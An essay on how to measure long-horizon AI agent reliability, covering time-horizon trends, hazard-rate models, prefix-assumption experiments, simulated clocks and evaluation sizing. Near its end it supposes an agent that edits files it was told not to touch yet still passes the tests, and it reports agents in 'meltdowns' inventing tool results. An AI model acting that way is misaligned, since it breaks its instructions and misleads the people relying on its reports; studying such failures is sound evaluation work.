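Agents' time horizons have grown quickly. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR published its newest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that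 this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The individual horizon values are rough. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide partly because METR's suite had few very long tasks and many of their human times were guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

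A minute of human work is also an uneven unit of exposure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. An agent therefore needs to improve much less to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

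### A constant hazard per minute of human work

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treated METR's curve as a survival function, with human minutes as the exposure. The proposal was that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute a person would need, which gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The time horizon h is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. One reason to expect this is that a long task may be a chain of subtasks, each of which the agent must get right. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

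If an agent's failure rate is constant over a task, the task length at which it succeeds with probability p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than about nine minutes.

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of these lengths is 0.25, whereas a constant hazard rate predicts 0.32. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. He also judged, without a formal comparison, that a constant hazard rate fitted the six agents METR had plotted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter.

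Human results did not fit. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be about 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that is the value at six hours, so the mismatch is even larger than the essay suggests.)

### The case for a falling hazard

*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) withdrew Ord's earlier suggestion that the hazard rate is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which Ord took to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao) reports Hamilton's estimates of the shape parameter as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had lower hazard rates than older ones but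 similar shape parameters.

The shape makes a large difference to forecasts away from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a time horizon of 10 hours, the models give:

| Model | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 20-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93% | 25% | 6% | 8.7 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 92% | 27% | 9% | 5.4 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 20% | 31 seconds |

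An agent with a lower Weibull shape parameter does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. METR's log-logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic value, and concludes that horizons at such high reliability are deeply uncertain.

A doubling of every horizon implies that the hazard has halved only when the hazard is constant over the task. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, every horizon doubles when the hazard falls by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, so the same progress in METR's horizons would require a smaller improvement in the agent. The web version of the 2025 essay *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* includes a related argument that the hazard must have halved whatever the survival curve. The mistake is to treat scale acceleration as if it were proportional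 hazards.

### Why a curve across tasks cannot show what happens within one

METR's curve compares different tasks. Suppose that every task has its own constant hazard λ per minute, so that an agent completes a task of length t with probability exp(−λt). Suppose also that λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate on tasks of length t is then

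S(t) = ∫ exp(−λt) × h × exp(−λh) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

with the integral running over all positive values of λ. This is exactly METR's curve with β equal to 1. Its hazard falls with t, although the hazard within each task is constant, for the same reason that a batch of weak and strong units has a falling hazard. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao proves a more general result for a model in which each task has a cumulative hazard of Z × (t/s)^k. Z is the task's difficulty, which varies between tasks but has a distribution that does not depend on task length. The constant s and the within-task Weibull shape k are the same for all tasks. In this model, a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k equal to or greater than β. A fitted Weibull shape also gives only a lower limit for k.

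A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore shows only that the shape within a task is at least 0.6, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which an analyst could easily have mistaken for evidence of a steeply falling hazard. Adding more tasks would not distinguish between these explanations, because they predict exactly the same curve.

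### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on the same task, and the agreement between those runs contains information that the average success rate leaves out. If an agent's success probability on a task is p and the runs are independent, two runs both succeed with probability p². In Zhao's model,

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

An agent is therefore as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a task as to succeed once on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. For an agent with a time horizon of 60 minutes, the task length at which two runs both succeed half the time is 30 minutes if k is 1, 42 minutes if k is 2, and 25 minutes if k is 0.8. An evaluator can measure that length and use it to calculate k.

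Strong agreement between runs suggests a higher k. If an agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others of the same length, the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. Those differences flatten the overall success curve, so the curve within any single task must fall more steeply with length than the overall one.

METR's runs on the same task do agree strongly. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent of one another and of the task's particular difficulty. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's finding that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary time horizon. With a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter. A ratio of 2.33 corresponds to a k of about 1.6.

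Runs can also agree because something outside the task affected them. If an evaluator starts eight runs together and a server fault spoils all of them, the task looks harder than it is, and the estimate of k comes out too high. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches.

### The prefix assumption

Even a correct estimate of k describes only how success depends on task length. To infer from it how the hazard changes during a run, an analyst must assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard for the agent as the same steps given as a short task (the prefix assumption). METR's data cannot confirm this because METR never gives an agent the same task at two lengths.

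Suppose an agent completes 90% of half-hour tasks and 60% of one-hour tasks. These rates fit either a rising or a constant hazard during the one-hour tasks. The hazard would be rising if the agent got through the first half hour 90% of the time and then failed in a third of the remaining runs. It would be constant if the one-hour tasks were harder from the start and the agent had about a 77% chance of getting through each half hour.

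Zhao proves that this ambiguity is general. If lengthening a task never makes it easier to finish, a model that satisfies the prefix assumption can reproduce all the end-of-task results even when the assumption is false, so no statistical method can detect the error from those results. The data can refute the assumption only in unusual cases, such as when agents succeed more often on longer tasks.

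With that limitation, Zhao reanalysed two public releases of METR's data, containing about 41,600 and 24,000 runs. None of the main analyses gave a 95% interval for k that lay wholly below 1, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard. For the leading models, meaning those with time horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay wholly above 1:

| Runs included | Older release: models with k above 1 | Newer release: models with k above 1 |
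|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed with people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The estimate of k was about 2.2 for GPT-5.2, with an interval from just above 1 to about 5, and about 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The bottom row shows a serious weakness in the reanalysis. In the newer release, the evidence for a k above 1 disappears when the analysis leaves out tasks whose human times METR only estimated. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or differences between the kinds of task may explain this, but could not identify the cause. The reanalysis is more convincing in removing the support for a falling hazard than in showing that the hazard rises.

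### The same steps in a short task and a long one

Zhao tested the prefix assumption directly with a task that can be lengthened without changing its beginning, so a 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplies the current value by the next number in one list, adds the next number in the other, and reports the result.

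The first experiment ran an open model, Qwen3-8B, eight times at each task length on each of 100 sets of numbers. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it had 48. It did worse in the longer task on 65 sets, equally well on 18 and better on 17. Three further comparisons on new sets gave gaps of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 percentage points, the first two under different sampling settings.

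Tasks of 48 steps were too easy for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, so Zhao compared how often it got the first 48 steps right in tasks of 48 and 96 steps. The rate was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer tasks. In 69 of the 800 longer runs the model gave no readable answer, and these counted as failures. If all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps, the gap would still have been at least 22.8 points.

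Qwen3-8B's errors were concentrated near the end of the shorter task. Under the settings its developers recommend, runs that had been correct up to step 18 had an error rate over steps 19 to 24 of 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

A longer task changes two things at once, because the model has to produce more answers and also reads longer lists. Zhao separated them with prompts that contained lists for the long task but asked only for the first half of the values. These prompts needed an extra sentence telling the model where to stop, so the effect of that sentence is listed separately:

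| Part of the gap, in percentage points | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Request for more steps | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Extra sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists explain essentially the whole gap for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b. They added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less text than researchers usually need to show that long inputs hurt performance. The model may have looked up the wrong entry more often in a longer list, but it also wrote about 1.4 times as much text with the longer lists, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

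When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the rate for the first 24 steps of a short task. The later steps were therefore not harder in themselves. The restart shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so either change could have reduced the errors. The restart also required the correct value at step 24, which an operator in the middle of a real task may not have.

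Zhao also compared the two halves of the same runs, which does not require the prefix assumption. If the hazard accumulates no faster in the second half than in the first, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. The average success rate was 49.5 points below this minimum in the first experiment, and 13.2 points below the corresponding minimum on gpt-oss-20b over 96 steps. The hazard was therefore higher in the second half for at least some sets of numbers.

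Errors became more frequent late in a run, and the early steps were also harder in a longer task. An analyst who saw only the final results would have attributed both effects to a rising hazard. In the first experiment, using only the final results gave a k of about 7.4, compared with 3.8 from the steps within runs.

These results are strong, but the task was narrow. The models did arithmetic from a list, without tools or an environment that could change, and a single error normally made everything after it wrong. The results show that the prefix assumption can fail badly, but not how often it fails in the work that METR tests.

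### Geometric decay and a doubtful rise in the hazard

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, varied the number of steps in four kinds of artificial task and analysed 10,664 runs by nine models. The agent had to keep account balances in the first kind, track the value of a variable in the second and apply a series of edits to a string in the third. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain and had to call a tool at each link to find out where it led. All nine models, which included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

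If each step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H, which amounts to a constant hazard per step. Mittal compared this geometric law with two alternatives, a straight line and a threshold beyond which success collapses, and found that it fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The comparison did not include a moderately falling or rising hazard, so the result gives little reason to prefer a constant hazard to a Weibull hazard with a shape parameter of, say, 0.8 or 1.3.

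The hidden-chain task shows how far success can depart from a constant hazard. If the hazard per step were constant and the same at every length, success at 16 links would be the square of success at 8:

| Model | Success at 4 links | Success at 8 links | Expected at 16 links | Observed at 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 45% | 27% |
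| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 4% | 7% |

The percentages are consistent with about 15 runs per cell, so the smaller differences could easily be chance, but the drop for Qwen2.5-72B is too large to be chance. Its hazard may have risen along the chain, or the longer chains may have been harder from the first link.

Mittal also reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises within runs. That does not follow, because accuracy would also fall under a constant hazard. The paper observes that agents rarely recover from an error, so a late step is often wrong only because an earlier one was, and the share of runs that are still correct shrinks with each step.

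If errors were always permanent, the figures would suggest a falling hazard. About 42% of runs would have gone wrong by the middle of the first third, and only about a quarter of the rest by the middle of the last third. Pooling strong and weak models could alone produce that pattern. To measure the hazard, an analyst has to count first errors among the runs still correct at each step.

The paper's forecasts for longer tasks need similar care. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and a projected success rate of 42% over eight steps, but a reliability of 0.61 at every step would give a success rate of 0.61^8, or about 2%. The 42% figure makes sense only as an average of separate projections, raised by a few very reliable combinations of model and task.

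To separate the number of steps from the length of the context, Mittal gave the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, and all together in a single prompt. The results below measure the change in the log-odds of success each time the number of operations doubled:

| How the agent received the operations | Change per doubling |
|---|---|
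| One per turn, full history | −0.44 |
| One per turn, shortened history | −0.69 |
| All in one prompt | −0.40 |

Success fell fastest with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The practical warning against shortening the history is sound, since doing so made these agents worse. But it also removed the agents' record of their earlier work, and losing that record may have hurt more than the shorter context helped. With everything in one prompt, the text still grew with the number of operations.

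### Success by task duration, and "meltdowns"

More realistic tasks appear in Khanal, Tao and Zhou's *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of software engineering, web research and document processing. The authors ran 10 open models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. With a standard agent loop, the average success rates were:

| Human time | Success rate |
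|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues say that success declines faster than independent errors at a constant rate would predict. For Qwen3 30B, they treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones, which predicts a success rate of 33%, and they observed 22%. But those tasks take a human at least six times as long as the shortest ones, so a constant failure rate per human minute would predict a success rate below 22%. The strongest models declined far more slowly than such a rate would predict. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks and 79.8% of the longest. The longest tasks take a human at least 24 times as long, so a constant rate would predict a success rate of at most 17%.

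The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of the agent's exposure here. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. On a scale that gives partial credit, the average score for software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but for documents it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

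Another of their results is relevant to the prefix assumption. The share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before the agent completed even the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, it rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues attribute these increases to errors that persist from step to step. A simpler explanation is that the long tasks were harder from the beginning, as in Zhao's experiments. The first subtask of a long task may also contain more work.

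The study also reports how often agents had a "meltdown", in which they switched from coherent work to confused behaviour such as looping or inventing tool results. On the longest tasks, the rate was 19% for DeepSeek V3, 13% for MiniMax M2.5, and between 0 and 4% for the other models. DeepSeek V3's median meltdown began at step 17. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 were among the three most successful models, and Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which they sometimes lose control of.

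The definition of a meltdown makes these rates hard to interpret. It is based on the entropy of the tools an agent used within a window of five steps, which is high when the agent uses many tools about equally. A meltdown began when this entropy exceeded 1.711 bits and was higher than it had been five steps earlier. Three tools used equally have an entropy of only 1.585 bits, so a window must contain at least four different tools to count. An agent that reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and searches for an error message could therefore qualify while working well. The definition would also miss an agent stuck repeating one call, because its entropy is zero. Longer runs contain more windows, which gives them more chances to cross the threshold.

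### Why the studies disagree

The falling hazard that Ord describes is compatible with the rising hazard in Zhao's experiments, because Ord's comes from comparing different tasks. Zhao's experiments provide the clearest measurements within runs, but they use arithmetic that hardly resembles an agent's work.

The disagreement about context length comes from different experiments. Agents got worse when Mittal removed text they needed, and models got worse when Zhao added list entries they did not need. These results are compatible because an agent can perform worse both when it loses its own record and when it has to find the right line in a longer one.

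The studies also count failures differently. In Zhao's arithmetic, the first wrong value counts as a failure, whereas METR counts only mistakes the agent never repairs. An agent that gets better at repairing its mistakes could have a rising error rate per step and still succeed on longer tasks.

None of the four sets of results measures drift directly. An agent that fixes a program but ignores an instruction not to touch certain files can still pass the tests and count as a success. Its hazard of breaking instructions might therefore rise during a run while its hazard of failing the task falls.

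Until someone measures the hazard within long agent runs, evaluators have no good basis for assuming it has any particular shape, including the constant hazard that would make many short runs equivalent to a long one. Measuring it need not take much work. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, and include tasks of different lengths that begin in the same way. To try this, Zhao repeatedly split the 100 sets of numbers from an experiment in half and used each half at only one length. With 50 sets at each length, the test detected the failure of the prefix assumption in all 200 splits of one experiment and 76% of the splits of another.

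## Replacing one long run with many short runs or with removed idle time

Engineers can shorten a test without adding stress by running a product without its usual pauses, or by running many units briefly and adding up the running time. Both methods are attractive for evaluating agents because neither requires a law relating stress to lifetime, but each depends on its own assumption.

### Running a product more often

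Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week, or about 5,000 loads. A test machine that does 112 loads a week reaches 5,000 loads in about 10 months. This is called use-rate acceleration. Engineers can learn something useful within weeks because they don't have to wait for every bearing to fail.

The acceleration factor is the test rate divided by the normal rate, which is 112/8 = 14. This factor is correct if a bearing survives the same number of loads regardless of how quickly they follow one another, a condition called reciprocity. Electrical insulation comes close to meeting this condition. When researchers raised the frequency of the applied voltage from 60 to 412 hertz, the insulation failed about 6.9 times sooner, which matches the ratio of the frequencies.

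Reciprocity can fail in either direction. A toaster that has no time to cool between cycles gets hotter than it would in normal use, and may fail after fewer cycles. Some copier parts last for more cycles when the machine prints faster, so a fast test makes them look more durable than they are. Products can also deteriorate while unused. If a washing machine's rubber seal hardens over 12 years whether or not the machine is used, a 10-month test will miss the hardening.

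When reciprocity fails, engineers often raise the ratio of the rates to a power p, which they estimate by testing at two or more rates. If p were 0.8 for the bearing, the factor would be about 8 instead of 14, and a median of 10 months in the test would mean about 7 years at home.

### Skipping the hours when an agent waits

Many agents spend most of their time waiting for a user's reply or for the next morning. Nothing happens inside the model between calls, so a test can skip the wait without changing the model. But the date, the agent's memory and its environment may change during the wait, and the test has to reproduce those changes.

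*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Apple that removes idle time with a simulated clock. The clock runs at normal speed while the agent works and jumps to the next scheduled event when nothing is running. The agent's software reads the simulated time from the operating system, so its notes carry the right dates. In a benchmark of 30 workdays spread over 40 calendar days, the median run took 5.9 hours across 100 runs, a speed-up of 162 times.

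In one run, the saving came from 70 clock jumps, which skipped 39.5 days in 22 seconds. The remaining work took about 11 hours at normal speed. One jump stopped at 2 a.m. so that the agent's memory software could run its nightly cleanup, which condensed eight saved facts into three. A test that jumped straight to the next morning would have left the agent with a different memory. Overnight jobs like this change an agent while it is idle, much as a seal hardens while a machine is off.

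Jung and colleagues also made what amounts to a reciprocity check by running the same agent on 50 scenarios from an existing benchmark, GAIA-2, seven times each on the original software, on their own system with a continuous clock, and on that system with jumps. The success rates overlapped. A run on the new system and a run on the original disagreed about as often as two runs on the same system. This is good evidence that the jumps do little harm in short scenarios. It doesn't cover the 40-day benchmark, which would have needed a comparison run lasting 40 real days.

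The speed-up depends on how much of the time the agent would have been idle. In the GAIA-2 scenarios with timed events, the clock jumped in only about half the runs, and the largest speed-up was 4.3 times. An agent that already works without pause gains nothing, and agents like those in the 11-day Fermat project would gain little.

### Choosing how simulated time passes

A simulated clock needs a rule for how much time passes while the model thinks. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) defines three rules, in which the world advances by the model's actual thinking time, stands still, or advances according to the number of tokens the model generates. The clock in *ARE* (2025), the platform on which GAIA-2 was built, runs while the agent works and pauses while the agent waits for the user.

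*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in an organization for a simulated workday. Each of the agent's turns takes a fixed 30 simulated seconds, whichever model is running. A slow server therefore cannot cause a missed deadline, which makes the results easier to reproduce, but the test also cannot detect that an agent thinks too slowly for the job.

The rule also determines which situations can arise. In the GAIA-2 runs by Jung and colleagues, 36% of notifications reached the Claude Code agent while it was doing other work. If the environment paused while the model was thinking, many of those interruptions, and any mistakes they cause, could not happen.

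### What a simulated clock cannot shorten

A long run is slow mainly because each step needs the result of the one before, so its steps cannot run in parallel. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* presents software that cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours by running agent evaluations on hundreds of virtual machines at once. This was possible because its 21,730 runs did not depend on each other.

Later steps also depend on the notes and conversation history the agent has accumulated. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent that used an old experimental note to improve a later solution. In the same system, an agent that had decided to stop and was restarted from the same conversation mostly decided to stop again. A short run that starts with an empty context has neither the note nor the earlier decision, so it cannot reproduce either behaviour.

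An evaluation can compress slow events outside the agent only after they have happened. *FutureSim* (2026) replays recorded news one day at a time. The agent searches the articles published so far, makes forecasts, and calls a function that moves the simulation to the next day, when it may learn how some of its forecasts turned out. This works well for forecasting because the forecasts don't affect the news. It would not work for an agent that negotiates with a supplier, because a recording has no reply to an offer the supplier never received.

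Simulated people can answer, but then the result depends on how well they imitate real ones. Language models play the 482 coworkers in *CoworkerBench*. Barres and colleagues cite two studies in which changing only the simulated people changed agents' scores, and they discard any run in which the scripted events did not occur as written. Their tasks last one workday. Over several months, real users may check an agent's work less often or give it harder jobs. An evaluator would have to know about such changes in advance to script them.

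### Adding up many short runs

Engineers who test many units often add up the units' running time, as Analog Devices does with its device hours. NIST does the same, but only for equipment with a constant failure rate.

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 1,000 independent runs of 10 steps, or 10,000 steps in total, and sees no failures. If the hazard is constant, then by the 3/T rule from the section on soak testing, it is below 0.0003 per step with 95% confidence. The chance that the agent survives 1,000 steps is then at least exp(−0.0003 × 1,000), or about 74%.

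Now drop the assumption of a constant hazard. The 1,000 clean runs directly limit only the cumulative hazard over the first 10 steps, which is below 3/1,000 = 0.003. For a Weibull distribution with shape k, the cumulative hazard grows as the kth power of exposure, so the limit at 1,000 steps is

H(1,000) = 0.003 × (1,000/10)^k

With a shape parameter of 2, this equals 30, and the survival probability could be as low as exp(−30), or about 10⁻¹³. The agent's true survival probability might be far higher, but these runs cannot rule out a value that low.

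The evaluator could have divided the same 10,000 steps differently. The table gives the lowest chance of surviving 1,000 steps that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no failures.

| Test without failures | Shape 0.5 | Shape 1 | Shape 1.5 | Shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of 10 steps | 97% | 74% | 5% | 10⁻¹³ |
| 100 runs of 100 steps | 91% | 74% | 39% | 5% |
| 10 runs of 1,000 steps | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |

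Ten full-length runs support the figure of 74% however the hazard changes during a run. The short runs do no better when the hazard is constant and can provide almost no evidence when it rises. They support a higher figure only if the hazard falls, and the evidence on how an agent's hazard changes within a run does not justify assuming this. Short runs are faster because they can all run at once, and cheaper because an agent that rereads its whole history at every step uses more tokens per step as the run gets longer.

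More short runs would help only slowly. Even if the evaluator knew that the shape was 2, supporting a survival probability of 74% would take 100,000 clean runs of 10 steps, or a million steps in all. Mittal advises developers to measure reliability per step on their own tasks and then plan for less than a constant hazard would predict, because the hazard may rise. That is sensible, but the right safety margin depends on the unknown shape. If a constant hazard predicts 74% survival, a shape of 1.2 lowers that to 47%, and a shape of 1.5 lowers it to 5%.

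Pooling also needs the prefix assumption, since a 10-step task may be easier than the first 10 steps of a 1,000-step task. The step count can also mislead, because repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80 (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). If two agents each fail such a task, one after 20 steps and the other after 80, the second will appear to have a quarter of the first's failure rate per step. In a 98-action run described in the same paper, only two actions changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. For mistakes of that kind, a failure rate per outside change would be more informative than a rate per step.

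### Sizing an evaluation

The calculation above treats the 1,000 runs as independent draws from the agent's real work. An evaluator who has written 10 tasks and runs each 100 times has much less evidence. Even if 5% of real tasks always made the agent fail, there would be a 60% chance that none of the 10 was among them, in which case all 1,000 runs would succeed.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for the uncertainty in an average success rate. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance is

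(τ² + w/N) / M

where τ² is the variance in success probability between tasks and w is the average variance of a single run on a given task. More runs per task shrink only the second term.

To adapt one of their examples, suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of tasks and an 80% chance on the rest. Running 100 tasks eight times each gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. Running 800 tasks once each takes the same number of runs but gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Even unlimited repetition of the 100 tasks would only reduce the standard error to 2.6 points. Milletarì and Kundu add that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

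Repeating runs is still worthwhile when users need an agent to succeed every time. The best agent in *CoworkerBench* succeeded in 68.2% of single runs. Over three runs, it solved 84.0% of tasks at least once but only 50.0% every time. If all tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, those figures would have been about 97% and 32%. The agent therefore handles some tasks much more reliably than others.

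The size of an evaluation also depends on what it is meant to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of two percentage points, it takes about 9 runs of each agent through a benchmark, while an improvement of one point takes 36. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends the decision study, a method from educational testing. Evaluators estimate how much scores vary between tasks, between versions of the surrounding software and between benchmarks, then predict how much more reliable a larger evaluation would be before running it. The paper is about whether a ranking of agents would hold up under new conditions, and it warns that adding tasks does not always help.

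The ranking of agents could also change with task length, so a developer who compared them only on short tasks might choose the worse one for long tasks. Khanal and colleagues argue that deployed agents need to succeed consistently over repeated attempts on tasks of varying duration, but existing benchmarks measure success on a single attempt.

For an acceptance test, evaluators must decide how many failures to allow. Suppose they want 95% confidence that an agent averages at least 1,000 steps between failures, and they assume a constant hazard. Using NIST's factors, the test must run for 3,000 steps if it allows no failures, 4,740 if it allows one, or 16,960 if it allows up to ten. An agent that averages 2,000 steps between failures, twice the requirement, would pass the shortest test only 22% of the time and the longest 77% of the time.

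### Using full-length runs to check the hazard

The timing of failures in full-length runs shows how the hazard changes over time. If failures are rare, about half will come in the first half of the run when the hazard is constant, a quarter when the Weibull shape parameter is 2, and about 71% when it is 0.5.

Estimating the shape takes many failures. NIST's rule of thumb is that at least ten usually give a reasonable estimate and fewer than five often give a very inaccurate one. When failures are rare, the 95% interval for the shape with ten failures runs from about half the estimate to 1.7 times it, so an estimate of 1.5 would be compatible with a constant hazard. Forty failures would narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the estimate, but if 1% of full-length runs fail, an evaluator would need about 4,000 runs to see that many.

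For rare failures, evaluators will seldom be able to measure the shape, so a forecast from short runs will depend on a guess about it. A few full-length runs can still exclude the worst possibilities. If three such runs finish without a failure, evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent survives to full length more than about 37% of the time. This bound is modest, but it rules out the survival probability of 10⁻¹³ that was still possible after 1,000 short runs.

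Full-length runs can also supply starting points for short ones. An evaluator who saves the agent's context, memory and files every 100 steps can later start many 10-step runs from each save and estimate the hazard at each stage. Unlike runs that start from an empty context, these include the agent's accumulated history. But if all the saves come from three long runs, they represent only three histories, and a problem that develops in one run in 50 will probably be missing from all of them.

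## Processes that could make a language-model agent degrade over a long run

Full-length runs are slow and expensive, so evaluators want a test that makes late failures appear sooner. Engineers could justify such a test for the leaking bookstore server because they knew what was building up, how fast it grew and at what level the server would fail. Researchers have proposed several processes by which an agent might degrade in a similar way. An accelerated test based on one of these processes would also need a law that correctly predicts untested cases.

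### Errors in the context

Much of a language model's training teaches it to continue text in the most likely way, so a context full of mistakes may make another mistake more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls this self-conditioning and tests it on a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

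All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline came from new errors.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, which shows the effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with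 an error-free history, but errors in the history made them less accurate.

By contrast, when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers.

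Reasoning protects models from earlier errors better on some tasks than on others. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem, told them to check each attempt, and asked for a new solution. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one failed attempt cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18% and that of Qwen3-32B from 65% to 41%. GPT-5 fell only from 89% to 88%, though it lost about six points on the 2025 problems. The instructions probably explain much of the difference between this study and the one that used running totals. A model can recompute a running total without looking at its old answers, but *Contextual Drag* required models to read the failed attempts.

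No one has formulated a general law for these effects. A second failed attempt slightly raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the 2024 problems but cut its accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 23% to 13%. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models became more susceptible as the number of wrong answers in the conversation grew, but the average loss ranged from 10% to 62% across models. A model's initial competence poorly predicted its loss.

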